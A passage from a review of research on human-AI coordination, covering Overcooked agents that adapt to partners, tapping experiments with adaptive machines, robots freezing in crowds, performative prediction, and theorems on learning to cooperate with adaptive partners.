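| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 159 | 166 | 103 | 107 |
| Copies of itself, in many kitchens | 203 | 175 | 82 | 52 |
| Partners with blocked situations | 333 | 316 | 246 | 168 |

Random actions helped in Coordination Ring and made almost no difference in Counter Circuit. Partners who pursued the task competently in different ways helped much more in both. The strangers differed between methods, so the comparison is not perfectly even. But the scores count against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that any noisy partner would do as well as a model of a person.

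### How accurate does the human model have to be?

None of this makes a human model unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues' agent predicted people's movements better than chance, although it had trained only with programs. It was still using a model of its partner, but one based on simulated partners instead of recordings.

These methods reduce the need to predict the average person precisely. A pool of partners can contain many unrealistic details without changing what the AI should do, but leaving out a common way of playing is much worse. The agents that had never encountered a tomato cook lost more than nine-tenths of the score possible with one. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reached a similar conclusion after examining whether its agent had found one human-like convention or had learned to handle more situations. People followed several conventions, and the agent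 did well because it had discovered more than one and could also cope when people departed from them.

More variety among training partners is not always better. Zhang and colleagues' partners were less varied in the standard kitchens, by their measure, than those of three rival methods whose agents did worse with people. In Kang and colleagues' tests in Counter Circuit, an agent that trained only with blocked partners scored 69 with strangers, compared with 168 when it also trained with copies of itself. A useful pool seems to need competent partners as well as unusual ones, and researchers don't yet have a good way to tell in advance whether a pool covers what people will do.

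It is also unclear how much a more accurate human model would improve an agent. Neither of the two human studies from 2026 included an agent trained purely on imitations of people, so they can't show whether training with a large set of human recordings would work better than training with varied simulated partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* describes a way to combine the two sources, in which a model learns first from simulated partners and then from a small amount of human play.

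Simulated partners can also be made more humanlike without recordings. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, did this for a game in which two players land a spacecraft, one using the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Their 45 simulated partners had reaction delays of roughly 140 to 190 milliseconds and could not notice small changes in speed or tilt. The researchers compared them with 20 people on 22 measures of how each flew the craft alone. The distance from the people was 4.12 for the constrained partners and 7.41 for ordinary agents. Two random halves of the human group were typically about 1.19 apart.

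When Simmons and colleagues used only partner programs from methods that neither agent had trained with, the agent trained with constrained partners scored about as well as one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. It may still have an advantage with people, because its training partners had similar delays and oversights. Simmons and colleagues plan to test this with 100 participants and to check whether the agents that score best with programs also score best with people.

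## Does adapting during play add anything?

An agent trained with many kinds of partner can use one compromise strategy with everybody. Or it can estimate from a person's first moves which kind of partner she is, and play the strategy that suits that kind. Carroll and colleagues suggested the second approach as future work in 2019, and several designs from 2025 and 2026 now use it.

### Estimating the partner's type

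Suppose that people in the Coordination Ring kitchen come in only two types. At each choice of direction, the clockwise type goes clockwise 80 per cent of the time, and the anticlockwise type does so 30 per cent of the time. Before play starts, the AI gives each type a probability of 0.5. Then the person goes clockwise. Under Bayes' rule, the AI multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made that move, and divides by the total:

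P(clockwise type) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

A second clockwise move raises the probability to 0.88, and a third raises it to 0.95.

The payoffs determine what the AI should do with this estimate. Suppose going clockwise gains 1 if the person is the clockwise type and loses 9 if she isn't, while waiting is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that she is the clockwise type, going is better than waiting only when *p* − 9(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.9. The AI should therefore wait for the third move. If a wrong guess lost only 1, one move would be enough.

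An agent with a compromise strategy can use it immediately, so estimating its partner's type is worthwhile only if enough play remains to make up for the delay. Estimating the type also doesn't help when the same response suits every type.

### Types learned from recordings

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent, TALENTS, whose partner types come from recordings of simulated players. One neural network compresses each stretch of play into a short list of numbers, and another uses that list to predict the player's next few actions. Players who act alike get similar numbers, so a clustering program can sort them into types. The prediction network can also generate the actions of any type, so it is used to simulate the agent's training partners. In each training game, the agent receives its partner's type label and learns which actions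 to favour with that type.

In a real game, nobody labels the person's type, so the agent uses each type to predict her next action and shifts weight towards the types that gave her actual move a high probability. With the learning rate set to 1, this is the same update as in the example above. The agent then acts as if the type with the most weight were certainly right, so unlike the AI in the example, it can't act more cautiously when it has little evidence.

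Bayes' rule in this form assumes that the type never changes. After ten clockwise moves, the odds in favour of the clockwise type are about 18,000 to 1. If the person then switches and goes anticlockwise every time, the AI needs eight of those moves before it rates the anticlockwise type as more likely. TALENTS speeds this up with a rule called *fixed share*, which takes a small fraction of the total weight after every update and divides it equally among all the types, so that no type's weight drops close to zero. With a fraction of 5 per cent, the AI needs only three anticlockwise moves instead of eight. But its confidence in the clockwise type then levels off at about 96 per cent, no matter how long the person keeps going clockwise.

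The test of fixed share replaced one simulated partner with another halfway through a game. A version of the agent without the sharing step failed to adjust and earned less in the second half. The swap did not depend on how the agent played, whereas a person may change in response to what the agent does.

In the human study, 119 people recruited online each played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, with a different agent in each round. The agents were TALENTS, GAMMA (from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*), and an agent trained as a best response to a pool of simulated partners, which did not estimate its partner's type. Scores differed between the agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003), and TALENTS scored higher than both others (p < .05). People also found teamwork with TALENTS more fluent than with the pool-trained agent, and trusted it more.

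This is good evidence for TALENTS as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adapting during play. TALENTS also trained differently from the other two, and people in the study didn't play with a version that had the type estimate switched off. With simulated partners, its advantage varied widely. When all the agents had trained with partners who had hidden preferences, TALENTS scored 842 in an open kitchen, compared with 470 for the pool-trained agent. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were nearly equal, at 648 and 640. In Forced Coordination, TALENTS did worse, scoring 57 to the other agent's 79. Its designers think weak training partners left it with too few rewards to learn from there.

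### Using earlier rounds as context

An agent can also adapt without sorting people into types. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to choose actions directly from a record of past rounds. They first trained a best response to each of 36 simulated partners, which had hidden preferences like those of the partners Yu and colleagues used. The transformer then received a record of rounds between one partner and its best response, along with a situation from elsewhere in the recordings, and had to choose the action that the best response would take there. Because the situation did not follow on from the record, the transformer couldn't succeed by continuing the sequence and had to use the record to choose an action that suited that partner.

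CooT starts with an empty record for each new partner. It adds each round as it finishes and keeps only the five most recent. The network never changes, so in game-theoretic terms, CooT follows a single fixed strategy in which its actions depend partly on what happened in earlier rounds.

Wang and colleagues tested CooT in Coordination Ring with 36 people. Each person played 32 rounds, eight in a row with each of four agents, in random order and without knowing which agent was which. The other three agents were one that imitated the best responses, one trained by Yu and colleagues' method and one trained by the method from *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training*.

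| Agent | Average score | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Maximum entropy | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

The main text gives no significance tests, but a rough one is possible for the preferences. If people had picked at random, CooT would have got about nine votes, and it would have got 18 or more in only about one in a thousand studies. So the preference is probably real, though it may not be due to adaptation. CooT's adaptivity rating was barely above that of the maximum entropy agent, which has no memory of earlier rounds. An average over eight rounds also doesn't show whether the score rose from the first round to the last, as it should if the agent was learning about the person.

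The results with simulated partners are harder to reconcile with the human study. In the same kitchen, CooT scored 38.3, slightly below the maximum entropy agent (40.3) and Yu and colleagues' method (41.1). It did better in kitchens that required more coordination, and it averaged 68.8 over five kitchens, compared with 56.2 for Yu and colleagues' method.

Other ways of adding adaptation to that method did not help. Retraining the agent on its games with the new partner left the average almost unchanged, at 56.3. Giving it a compressed summary of recent rounds lowered the average to 40.2, and PACE, an earlier agent that also tries to identify which training partner the new one resembles, scored 36.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that such summaries can mislead an agent about partners it has not met. Because of the same concern, TALENTS compares predictions with the new partner's actual moves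 instead of compressing that partner's play.

CooT's scores improved as its record of past play grew to five rounds and fell with longer records, probably because the oldest rounds described habits the partner had since dropped. When Wang and colleagues swapped one simulated partner for another with different preferences, CooT took between one and six rounds, 3.67 on average, to reach its usual score with the new partner. Six rounds would be most of the time each person in the human study spent with an agent.

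### Switching between skills

*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) introduces IAD, an agent split into a manager and a controller. The manager picks one of five or six skills based on play so far. The controller turns that skill into individual moves until a learned stopping rule returns the choice to the manager. If the agent is rewarded only for soup deliveries, the skills tend to become copies of one another, because each drifts towards whatever earns the most. IAD therefore gets extra reward in training when its moves under the current skill differ from its average behaviour across all skills.

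*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes a closely related agent, PASD. Its training instead rewards skills that lead to similar situations with different partners, and to different situations from those that other skills lead to.

They tested both agents against HiPT (Hierarchical Population Training), a 2023 method that also has a manager and skills. In each study, people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk played one session of about 20 minutes with HiPT and another with the new agent, in random order. Of the 30 people recruited for IAD, 24 completed both sessions. For PASD, 19 of 25 did. Both papers report gains of 22 to 47 per cent over HiPT. These were the average scores:

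| Kitchen | HiPT | IAD | PASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 118.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 198.2 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 60.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 62.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 35.0 |

The reported range doesn't match these averages, which imply gains of about 30 per cent in Coordination Ring and 75 per cent in Forced Coordination. The bigger problem is that the two studies give the same results after rounding, both for HiPT and for the new agents. Two separate experiments with different agents and different numbers of people would almost never agree so closely in all five kitchens. Neither paper explains the match, and until someone does, the two studies count as at most one uncertain result.

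Even if the gains are real, they don't show that adapting is better than not adapting, because HiPT also adapts by switching between skills. HiPT is also not an especially strong baseline. In Ahmad and colleagues' own tests with unfamiliar simulated partners, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play, which has no separate skills, outscored HiPT in four of the five kitchens.

### Does the score measure coordination?

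All these studies evaluate the agents mainly by how much soup the pair delivers. PASD's training shows why this can mislead. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, Ahmad and colleagues subtracted 20 points whenever the partner delivered a soup, as much as the team earned for it. They describe their extra rewards and penalties as a way to encourage complementary work. But this penalty also gives the agent a reason to make the deliveries itself, and it may raise the team's score by doing more of the job alone.

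In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had 23 people play 20 rounds of Cramped Room with an agent trained by self-play, which did not learn during the study. Another 36 people played 20 rounds in pairs. The human pairs improved steadily, but the scores of the people playing with the agent did not change significantly.

Yet those people did change how they played, even though the scores alone didn't show it. Over the 20 rounds they delivered a growing share of the soups, and the agent delivered fewer. McDonald and Gonzalez's explanation is that the agent could do most of the task alone, so its partner's improvement made little difference to the total. People also earned three cents for every dish delivered, which may have drawn some of them to that job. The comparison between the two groups is only suggestive, because McDonald and Gonzalez recruited them separately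 and present the study as a demonstration of their software.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Helping Whom?*, propose measuring *interdependence*, or how far teammates rely on each other's actions to reach their goal. For example, if one cook leaves an onion on the counter and the other puts it in the pot, the second action depends on the first. If each cook fetches and cooks their own onions, neither depends on the other, even if they deliver just as many soups. When Biswas and colleagues paired leading Overcooked agents with human models and with real people, interdependence was consistently low. A higher game score did not necessarily go with better teamwork by their measures. They consider questionnaires insufficient for assessing teamwork because people's impressions give only limited insight into how a pair works together.

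Low interdependence can be a sign of efficiency. If handing over an onion takes longer than carrying it to the pot, a good partner will not hand it over, which is a fair reason not to treat interdependence as a goal in itself. But a high score is still weak evidence of adaptation, because an agent that can fill the kitchen's orders alone will score well with almost anyone, however poor its model of them. Forced Coordination avoids this problem, since every soup there needs both cooks. With simulated partners, TALENTS did worse in that kitchen than the pool-trained agent.

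Some alternatives keep the score but compare it with something else. Wang and colleagues also divide an agent's score by the score of a best response trained for that particular partner, so the agent isn't penalised for having a weak partner. On average, CooT reached 57 per cent of the best response's score, and Yu and colleagues' method reached 44 per cent. But training the best response takes thousands of games with a partner whose play doesn't change, so the measure can't be used with people. An agent that works alone can also get the maximum score whenever working alone is the best response.

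Other researchers have looked for measures that don't depend on the score. Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth applied a measure of cooperation to programs that play Hanabi, a cooperative card game (*Quantifying Cooperation Between Rule-Based Hanabi Agents Using Information Theory*). Siu, Peña and colleagues used the same game to look for properties of an agent that predict whether people will like playing with it (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025). They measured the agents without human players, using task performance, information theory and game theory, then compared the results with the preferences of 241 people.

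Researchers could run two simple controls on the Overcooked agents. They could pair each agent with a partner who stands still, to see how much of its score it earns alone. They could also give an agent such as CooT the record of somebody else's rounds instead of its current partner's. If its score with the current partner stayed the same, its memory of that partner would not be improving its score.

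## What goes wrong when the person adapts back?

Designers usually build a human model from how people behaved before the AI existed, as Carroll and colleagues did. The AI then learns a best response to the way people act without it. Once it starts playing, people see what it does and change their own play, so deploying the AI can make even a perfectly accurate model wrong.

In McDonald and Gonzalez's study, people gradually took over deliveries from an AI that never changed. An AI that had planned around their first rounds would have underestimated how much they later delivered. Agents trained with fixed partners also tend to do worse with partners who adapt. A simple model of two partners helps explain why.

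### Two partners correcting the same error

Suppose that a person and a machine tap a steady beat together, and her tap lands 100 milliseconds after the machine's. She can bring her next tap forward, and the machine can delay its own. If she corrects a fraction *a* of the gap and the machine corrects a fraction *b*, then

next error = (1 − *a* − *b*) × last error.

A negative error means that she is now early. If the machine's human model predicts that she won't adjust at all, its best response is to correct the whole gap, so *b* = 1. The result depends on whether that prediction is right:

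| Person corrects (*a*) | Machine corrects (*b*) | Error is multiplied by | Error at successive taps (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | 100, −80, 64, −51, 41 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 100, −100, 100, −100, 100 |

With *a* = 0.8, the two keep overshooting, and the error takes ten taps to shrink to about a tenth. With *a* = 1, they never settle, like two people in a corridor who keep switching sides at the same moment. The error shrinks only if *a* + *b* is between 0 and 2, and it grows if the sum is above 2.

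If she corrects 0.8 of the error, a machine with that figure in its model can correct the other 0.2 and remove the error in one step. She still counts as a stationary partner, because she follows the same rule throughout. The machine's model of her only has to include her rule for responding to it, as well as where her tap would land if she didn't respond.

The problem is harder if both partners revise their rules. Any two fractions that add up to 1 work equally well, so the partners have to coordinate on which two to use. Suppose each starts by assuming that the other won't adjust. Both correct fully, so together they overshoot. When each notices that the other is correcting fully, both stop, and the error stays the same from tap to tap. When each notices that the other has stopped, both go back to correcting fully. The cycle continues because each partner correctly estimates the rule the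 other was just using, but both change their rules at the same time.

### Tapping with an adaptive machine

In one test of this model in Leipzig, six musically trained people tapped along with tones that a computer played about every half second. The computer shifted each tone towards the person's tapping by between 0 and 100 per cent of the last gap between tap and tone. These gaps varied least when it corrected about 44 per cent. Simulations fitted the results well with people always correcting about 40 per cent, whatever the computer did.

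The combined correction is a little less than the full correction given by the formula. Part of the difference comes from random delays in moving a finger. Such a delay doesn't make the next tap late, so fully correcting for it creates a new error. When the computer corrected more than about 46 per cent, early and late taps tended to alternate, as the formula predicts for overcorrection. On the curve fitted to the results, the gaps were about as variable when the computer corrected 88 per cent as when it corrected nothing. Only six people were tested, so the evidence for the exact optimum is limited, though the U-shape of the curve was statistically clear (p < .005).

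Fairhurst, Janata and Keller (2013), in *Being and Feeling in Sync with an Adaptive Virtual Partner*, used the same kind of machine with people in a brain scanner. Fink, Alexander and Janata (2022), in *The Groove Enhancement Machine (GEM)*, later reported that people kept time better when the machine corrected 25 or 50 per cent of the gap than when it did not adapt. At 75 or 100 per cent, they did significantly worse than with no adaptation. Brain areas associated with deliberate control were also more active with the overly adaptive partner, which suggests that keeping time with it took more mental effort.

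Fink and colleagues ran five further experiments, two with single tappers and three with groups of four. In the groups, the machine responded to the average gap. Correction of roughly 25 to 50 per cent improved synchronization in all five experiments. At 70 to 100 per cent, groups that could hear their own taps still benefited, but groups that could not hear them barely did. Enjoyment fell sharply at these high settings, especially without the sound. Even in this simple task, therefore, the point at which adaptation becomes excessive varies.

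The Leipzig researchers also programmed the computer to work against the person by moving each tone away from her expected next tap. If she had kept correcting 40 per cent of the error while the computer moved away by 100 per cent, the error would have grown by a factor of 1.6 at every tap. Yet all six people stayed in time, and none missed more than 2.2 per cent of their taps. The simulations could reproduce this only by assuming that people corrected more as the computer became less cooperative.

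The same people therefore behaved like stationary partners when the machine was helpful and like adaptive partners when it was unhelpful. A model of their behaviour built only from the helpful sessions would have predicted it well until the designers changed the machine.

Two partners can coordinate well even when each corrects for the other. *Follow you, follow me* (2010) describes an experiment in which pairs of people tried to tap a given beat while each listened to the other or to a computer. When both could hear each other, neither took the lead. At each tap, one tended to lengthen the interval while the other shortened it, and then they swapped. They synchronized as well as they did with a perfectly regular computer that did not respond to them. They did worse only when the other tapper was both irregular and unresponsive.

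Another way to avoid double correction is to let only one partner respond. *Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination* tested this with pairs making matching movements. When information flowed only from leader to follower, leaders kept their movements constant, and followers adjusted their speed and cut corners to keep up. Average timing did not differ detectably from an earlier experiment, but the evidence that the two were equal was weak.

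### Keeping together but losing the tempo

Two partners can also correct their timing errors and still fail at the task. The virtual partner in *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization* can shift its next tone, as in the experiments above, and can also make a lasting change to the length of its beat. If it adds a tenth of each gap to its beat, and a person keeps tapping 20 milliseconds late, the beat lengthens by 2 milliseconds each time, from 500 to 580 milliseconds after 40 beats.

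Something similar happened in Leipzig when the computer could change its beat. Two of the six people drifted from the original tempo, mostly towards a slower one, perhaps because they had misunderstood the instructions. They still stayed closely in time with the computer, so measuring synchronization alone would have missed the problem. The other four held the tempo themselves. If an AI follows its partner in everything, the person has to keep track of any goal that the two can miss while still matching each other, such as keeping to a set tempo.

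### The freezing robot

A robot in a crowd may instead stop moving. *Frozone* (2020) defines the *freezing robot problem* as a situation in which the robot's collision-avoidance system calculates that every possible velocity may cause a collision. The robot then halts, or moves back and forth without making progress. Trautman and Krause studied the problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

One cause is that predictions become less certain the further ahead the robot looks. Suppose two people are walking towards a robot with a 2-metre gap between them. For each second the robot looks ahead, its prediction of each person's sideways position becomes uncertain by another 20 centimetres. Four seconds ahead, each person could be 80 centimetres closer to the middle, so the robot can count on only 40 centimetres of free space. If it is 60 centimetres wide, it will treat the gap as unsafe. In a dense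 crowd, these uncertain areas can cover every route.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes earlier work arguing that a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's exact trajectory, if its planner has no model of how people and robots cooperate. Suppose two people normally walk 50 centimetres apart, but each will move 10 centimetres aside for an approaching robot, which widens the gap to 70 centimetres and lets the robot pass. Recordings made without the robot correctly show a gap of 50 centimetres, so a robot that treats those paths as fixed will never try to go through.

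Like a tapping machine that assumes *a* = 0, this robot leaves the person's response out of its human model. The tapping machine corrects too much as a result, while the robot finds no acceptable move. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* concludes that a robot needs a model of joint collision avoidance to navigate a dense crowd effectively. With such a model, the robot can consider routes that become safe only when people make room. The adaptation is still one-sided, because people can step aside without knowing how the robot plans.

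Designers have tried other remedies. *Frozone* predicts which pedestrians may cause the robot to freeze, estimates the area they are likely to block, and steers around it. *L2B* (2020) lets the robot address the people around it so that they clear a path. The paper presents this as a way to avoid freezing and the long detours that other planners take in heavy congestion.

A robot that predicts people will make room can make the opposite mistake, because someone looking at her phone may not move aside. A heavy robot should approach slowly enough to stop, and enter the gap only after she starts moving. People may also learn that the robot always stops for them, which gives them less reason to make room.

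### Retraining on behaviour that the AI caused

Designers can record how people behave around a deployed AI and train the next version on that data. But the data show how people responded to the old version, and people may respond differently to the new one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this loop and calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

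Suppose a robot waits at a crossing for as long as its model predicts people will need. The longer people expect it to wait, the more slowly they walk. If the predicted time is θ seconds, they take 4 + 0.5θ seconds on average. The first model predicts 6 seconds, and people take 7. The designers retrain it to predict 7, and people take 7.5. With further retraining, the predictions approach 8 seconds, where the average crossing time matches the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the behaviour it causes produces the same model again.

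They prove that repeated retraining reaches a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how strongly people's behaviour responds to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the *loss*, the penalty for a wrong prediction. A large γ means the penalty rises steeply as the model moves away from the best one for the current data. A small β means the slope of the penalty changes only gradually when the model or the data change. Retraining is therefore more likely to settle when people respond weakly to the model and one model fits the data clearly better than similar models.

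If the crossing robot's loss is the squared prediction error, γ and β are both 2, so the limit is 1. Each extra second of predicted time adds half a second to people's crossing, so ε is 0.5 and every retraining halves the gap between the prediction and 8 seconds. If each extra second of predicted time added a full second instead, ε would be 1. People would always take 4 seconds longer than predicted, and every retraining would add another 4 seconds to the robot's wait.

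Retraining may still work when ε is above the limit, but the guarantee no longer holds. Perdomo and colleagues give examples of failure when ε is too large, when the loss lacks the required curvature, and when its slope changes too abruptly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise finds no guarantee of convergence if any of these three conditions fails. When designers retrain on a limited number of recordings, the original proof requires ε to be less than half the usual limit and guarantees only that the model will come close to the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues tested simulated loan applicants who responded by a fixed rule, so their results do not show how large ε is when people work with a robot.

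Retraining can also make predictions swing back and forth. Suppose a navigation service predicts the share of drivers who will use a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the prediction is high, so that a predicted share of θ leads to an actual share of 1 − θ. If the service predicts that everyone will use the bridge, nobody does. The retrained model then predicts that nobody will use it, so everyone does. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0, just as the timing error keeps changing sign when both tappers correct it fully.

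Training on older recordings as well can dampen these swings. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from several previous versions of a model settles in a broader class of problems. In the bridge example, the designers could give equal weight to data from the last two versions. After predictions of 1 and 0, the next ones would be 0.5, 0.75, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.59, gradually settling at 0.5.

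A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, it lies close to the best model, the one whose predictions have the lowest average loss on the behaviour it causes. The limit on the distance between the two depends partly on ε and can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges, but the only stable model has the highest average loss of any model.

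Retraining can also keep a pair in a poor convention. In the earlier game with payoffs of 10 and 6, an AI trained on people who play B will also play B. People who see this have every reason to keep playing B, and their choices confirm the AI's model each time it is retrained.

The theory also assumes that the same model always causes the same behaviour in people, whenever it is deployed. But people remember earlier versions and may act on mistaken beliefs about the current one. Suppose that robots in a corridor start by keeping to their right and pedestrians to their left, so they block each other. Every night, the designers retrain the robots to match the side that pedestrians used that day, while the pedestrians decide to use the side that the robots used. The next day, the robots keep left and the pedestrians keep right, so they block each other again, and this repeats every day. If the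 designers skipped one night's retraining, the pedestrians would match the robots the next day, and later retraining would preserve the match.

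## Can an AI learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner?

In the tapping experiments, a machine that knew how much of each error the person would correct could remove the rest in one step. Designers rarely know how a person will adapt, so an AI would have to learn this by trying different actions and watching how the person responds. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning method can do so with every possible partner, even if the partner forgives all mistakes and the AI has unlimited time.

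The setting is a game that two players repeat forever. The AI knows the payoff for every combination of actions, but not the partner's strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. It also has a list of candidate strategies, such as "always keep right". Its goal is to do as well in the long run as the best candidate would have done.

### Two ways to measure regret

*Regret* is the gap between what a player got and what the best candidate strategy would have earned. The more common measure, *external regret*, takes the partner's recorded actions and works out what each candidate would have earned against them. This assumes that the partner would have done exactly the same whatever the AI did. *Adaptive regret* lets the partner respond:

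adaptive regret = average payoff from following the best candidate from the start − average payoff the AI actually gets.

Loftin and Oliehoek use the following game, in which the numbers are the AI's payoffs:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI plays A** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **AI plays B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the partner uses a *grim trigger* strategy: it plays 1 for as long as the AI plays A, but switches to 3 forever if the AI ever plays B. An AI that starts with B gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Against the partner's recorded actions, A would have earned 2 in the first round and 1 afterwards, so after 100 rounds the external regret is only 0.02 per round. But if the AI had played A from the start, it would have earned 2 in every round, so its adaptive regret is 1 per round in the long run.

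The AI cannot avoid this by being careful, because its partner may instead have the opposite trigger, playing 2 until the AI plays A and then 3 forever. Whichever action the AI plays first, it can no longer average 2 with one of these partners. If it starts with A with probability *q* and then sticks to its first choice, it averages 1 + *q* with the partner who wants A and 2 − *q* with the partner who wants B. The highest average it can guarantee with both is 3/2, at *q* = 0.5.

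Loftin and Oliehoek argue that grim triggers can arise even between partners who want to cooperate, because someone might well fall back on a safe but inferior strategy when a partner's early behaviour is not what they expected. A pedestrian whom the robot has bumped into once may take the stairs from then on. Since no learning method can undo such a decision, Loftin and Oliehoek also asked what is possible with partners who always give the AI another chance.

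### Partners who forgive

A partner is *flexible* if the AI can estimate its long-run response in a fixed number of rounds, whatever happened earlier. An AI can learn to cooperate with flexible partners by trying each candidate strategy for long enough, recording its average payoff and increasingly favouring the best. Methods of this kind, some nearly twenty years old when the theorem appeared, guarantee no adaptive regret.

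But many ordinary ways of learning are not flexible. In *fictitious play*, a player counts how often the other has taken each action and chooses the best response to those frequencies. Suppose a person plays this way in the game above and receives the same payoffs as the AI. After 100 rounds of A, she is playing 1. The AI now tries B. For the next 100 rounds she still expects A more than half the time, so she keeps playing 1 and they both get 0. She changes to 2 only after that, and B then earns 2 in every round.

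If the AI had started with 1,000 rounds of A, it would have had to keep playing B for 1,000 rounds to see the same change. No fixed trial length works, because a trial that is long enough early in the game is far too short later. This person is learning from experience and changes more slowly as she gains more of it, which is neither hostile nor strange.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a broader class of *open-ended* partners. If the AI commits forever to one of its candidate strategies, its long-run average payoff with an open-ended partner depends only on that strategy, not on what the AI did before. Every flexible partner is open-ended. So is anyone who uses fictitious play in a common-payoff game, because enough repetition outweighs any history. However, there is no fixed limit on how long an open-ended partner may take to respond.

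### Why no learning method is enough

The proof uses a game in which two players each pick one of *N* actions and get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For any learning method, Loftin and Oliehoek construct an open-ended partner that the method does badly with. This partner acts at random much of the time, and during those periods the AI scores 1/*N* on average whatever it does.

Suppose the AI always settles on one action eventually. Its partner acts at random until the AI has almost certainly settled. After that, whenever the AI has just taken the action it was least likely to settle on, the partner matches that action. Otherwise, the partner continues at random. With ten actions, the AI has at most a 10 per cent chance of having settled on the rewarded one, so it averages no more than about 0.2 when it could have averaged 1. It doesn't discover the better action because it has stopped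 trying others.

An AI that never stops exploring has the opposite problem. Its partner will match any action the AI repeats for long enough, but the partner's strategy includes a prediction of when the AI is likely to switch, and the required time is always slightly longer than that. With ten actions, the AI averages about 0.1, although it would have got 1 by sticking with any of them.

A learning method could also decide at random whether to settle or to go on exploring. Combining the two constructions covers this case and gives the general theorem. For any *N* of at least 3 and any learning method, there is an open-ended partner with whom the adaptive regret is at least

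½[(*N* − 2)/*N* − δ]²

where δ can be any positive number smaller than (*N* − 2)/*N*. If δ is negligible, the bound is 1/18, or about 0.056, for *N* = 3 and 0.32 for *N* = 10, and it approaches 0.5 as *N* grows. These figures are on the safe side. The line of the proof just before the final simplification gives about 0.083 and 0.36. According to Loftin and Oliehoek, most published methods either always settle or never do, and for these the loss with ten actions is far greater, at about 0.8 or 0.9.

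### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that for each learning method there is at least one bad partner. It doesn't imply that people are like that partner, who has to know the AI's algorithm, predict when the AI will give up on an action, and behave randomly until just after that point. Someone who wants the soup delivered wouldn't do this deliberately, but she may take longer to change her habits than the AI spends testing an action, and the AI will then draw the same wrong conclusion.

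The theorem averages all payoffs over infinitely many rounds, so a million wasted rounds at the start would not lower the AI's payoff. The bound therefore doesn't limit how much an AI would lose in a 400-step game of Overcooked, where even a flexible partner might need more time than the game allows.

If an AI decides at random whether to settle, the calculation of when it will next switch may never end, and then no computer could carry out the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore leave open whether some computable learning method could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

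They avoid this problem by assuming more about why the partner adapts. One proposed assumption is that people adapt only when they expect to gain by it, and otherwise use the simplest strategy that does equally well. If a person is sure the AI will always play A, always playing 1 earns her as much as the grim trigger and is simpler, so the assumption rules out the grim trigger. If she thinks A and B are equally likely, responding to what the AI does is worth the extra complexity.

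The other proposal assumes a limit on how many steps of reasoning people take. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, a level-0 player follows a fixed strategy without considering the partner, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and a level-2 player accounts for partners who are themselves responding. Loftin and Oliehoek did not prove that an AI could learn to cooperate under either assumption.

Later theory suggests that an AI may fail to learn to cooperate even with reasonable partners. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) examines whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with any partner who keeps external regret low and does well with others of the same kind. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, show that an AI with no prior data can fail to cooperate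 with a population of such partners. The members may recognise one another by an opening sequence of moves and stop cooperating with anyone who gets it wrong.

Recordings of the members playing together solve much of this problem. The AI can imitate them during the opening and then commit to a strategy that gives the partner a good payoff for responding optimally. Stopping the imitation early greatly reduces the data needed, which grows exponentially with the number of rounds imitated. In a game with two actions, the main factor in Loftin and colleagues' bound is about 4,000 for an opening of five rounds, but it would be a 61-digit number for a hundred rounds.

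### Training with partners who adapt

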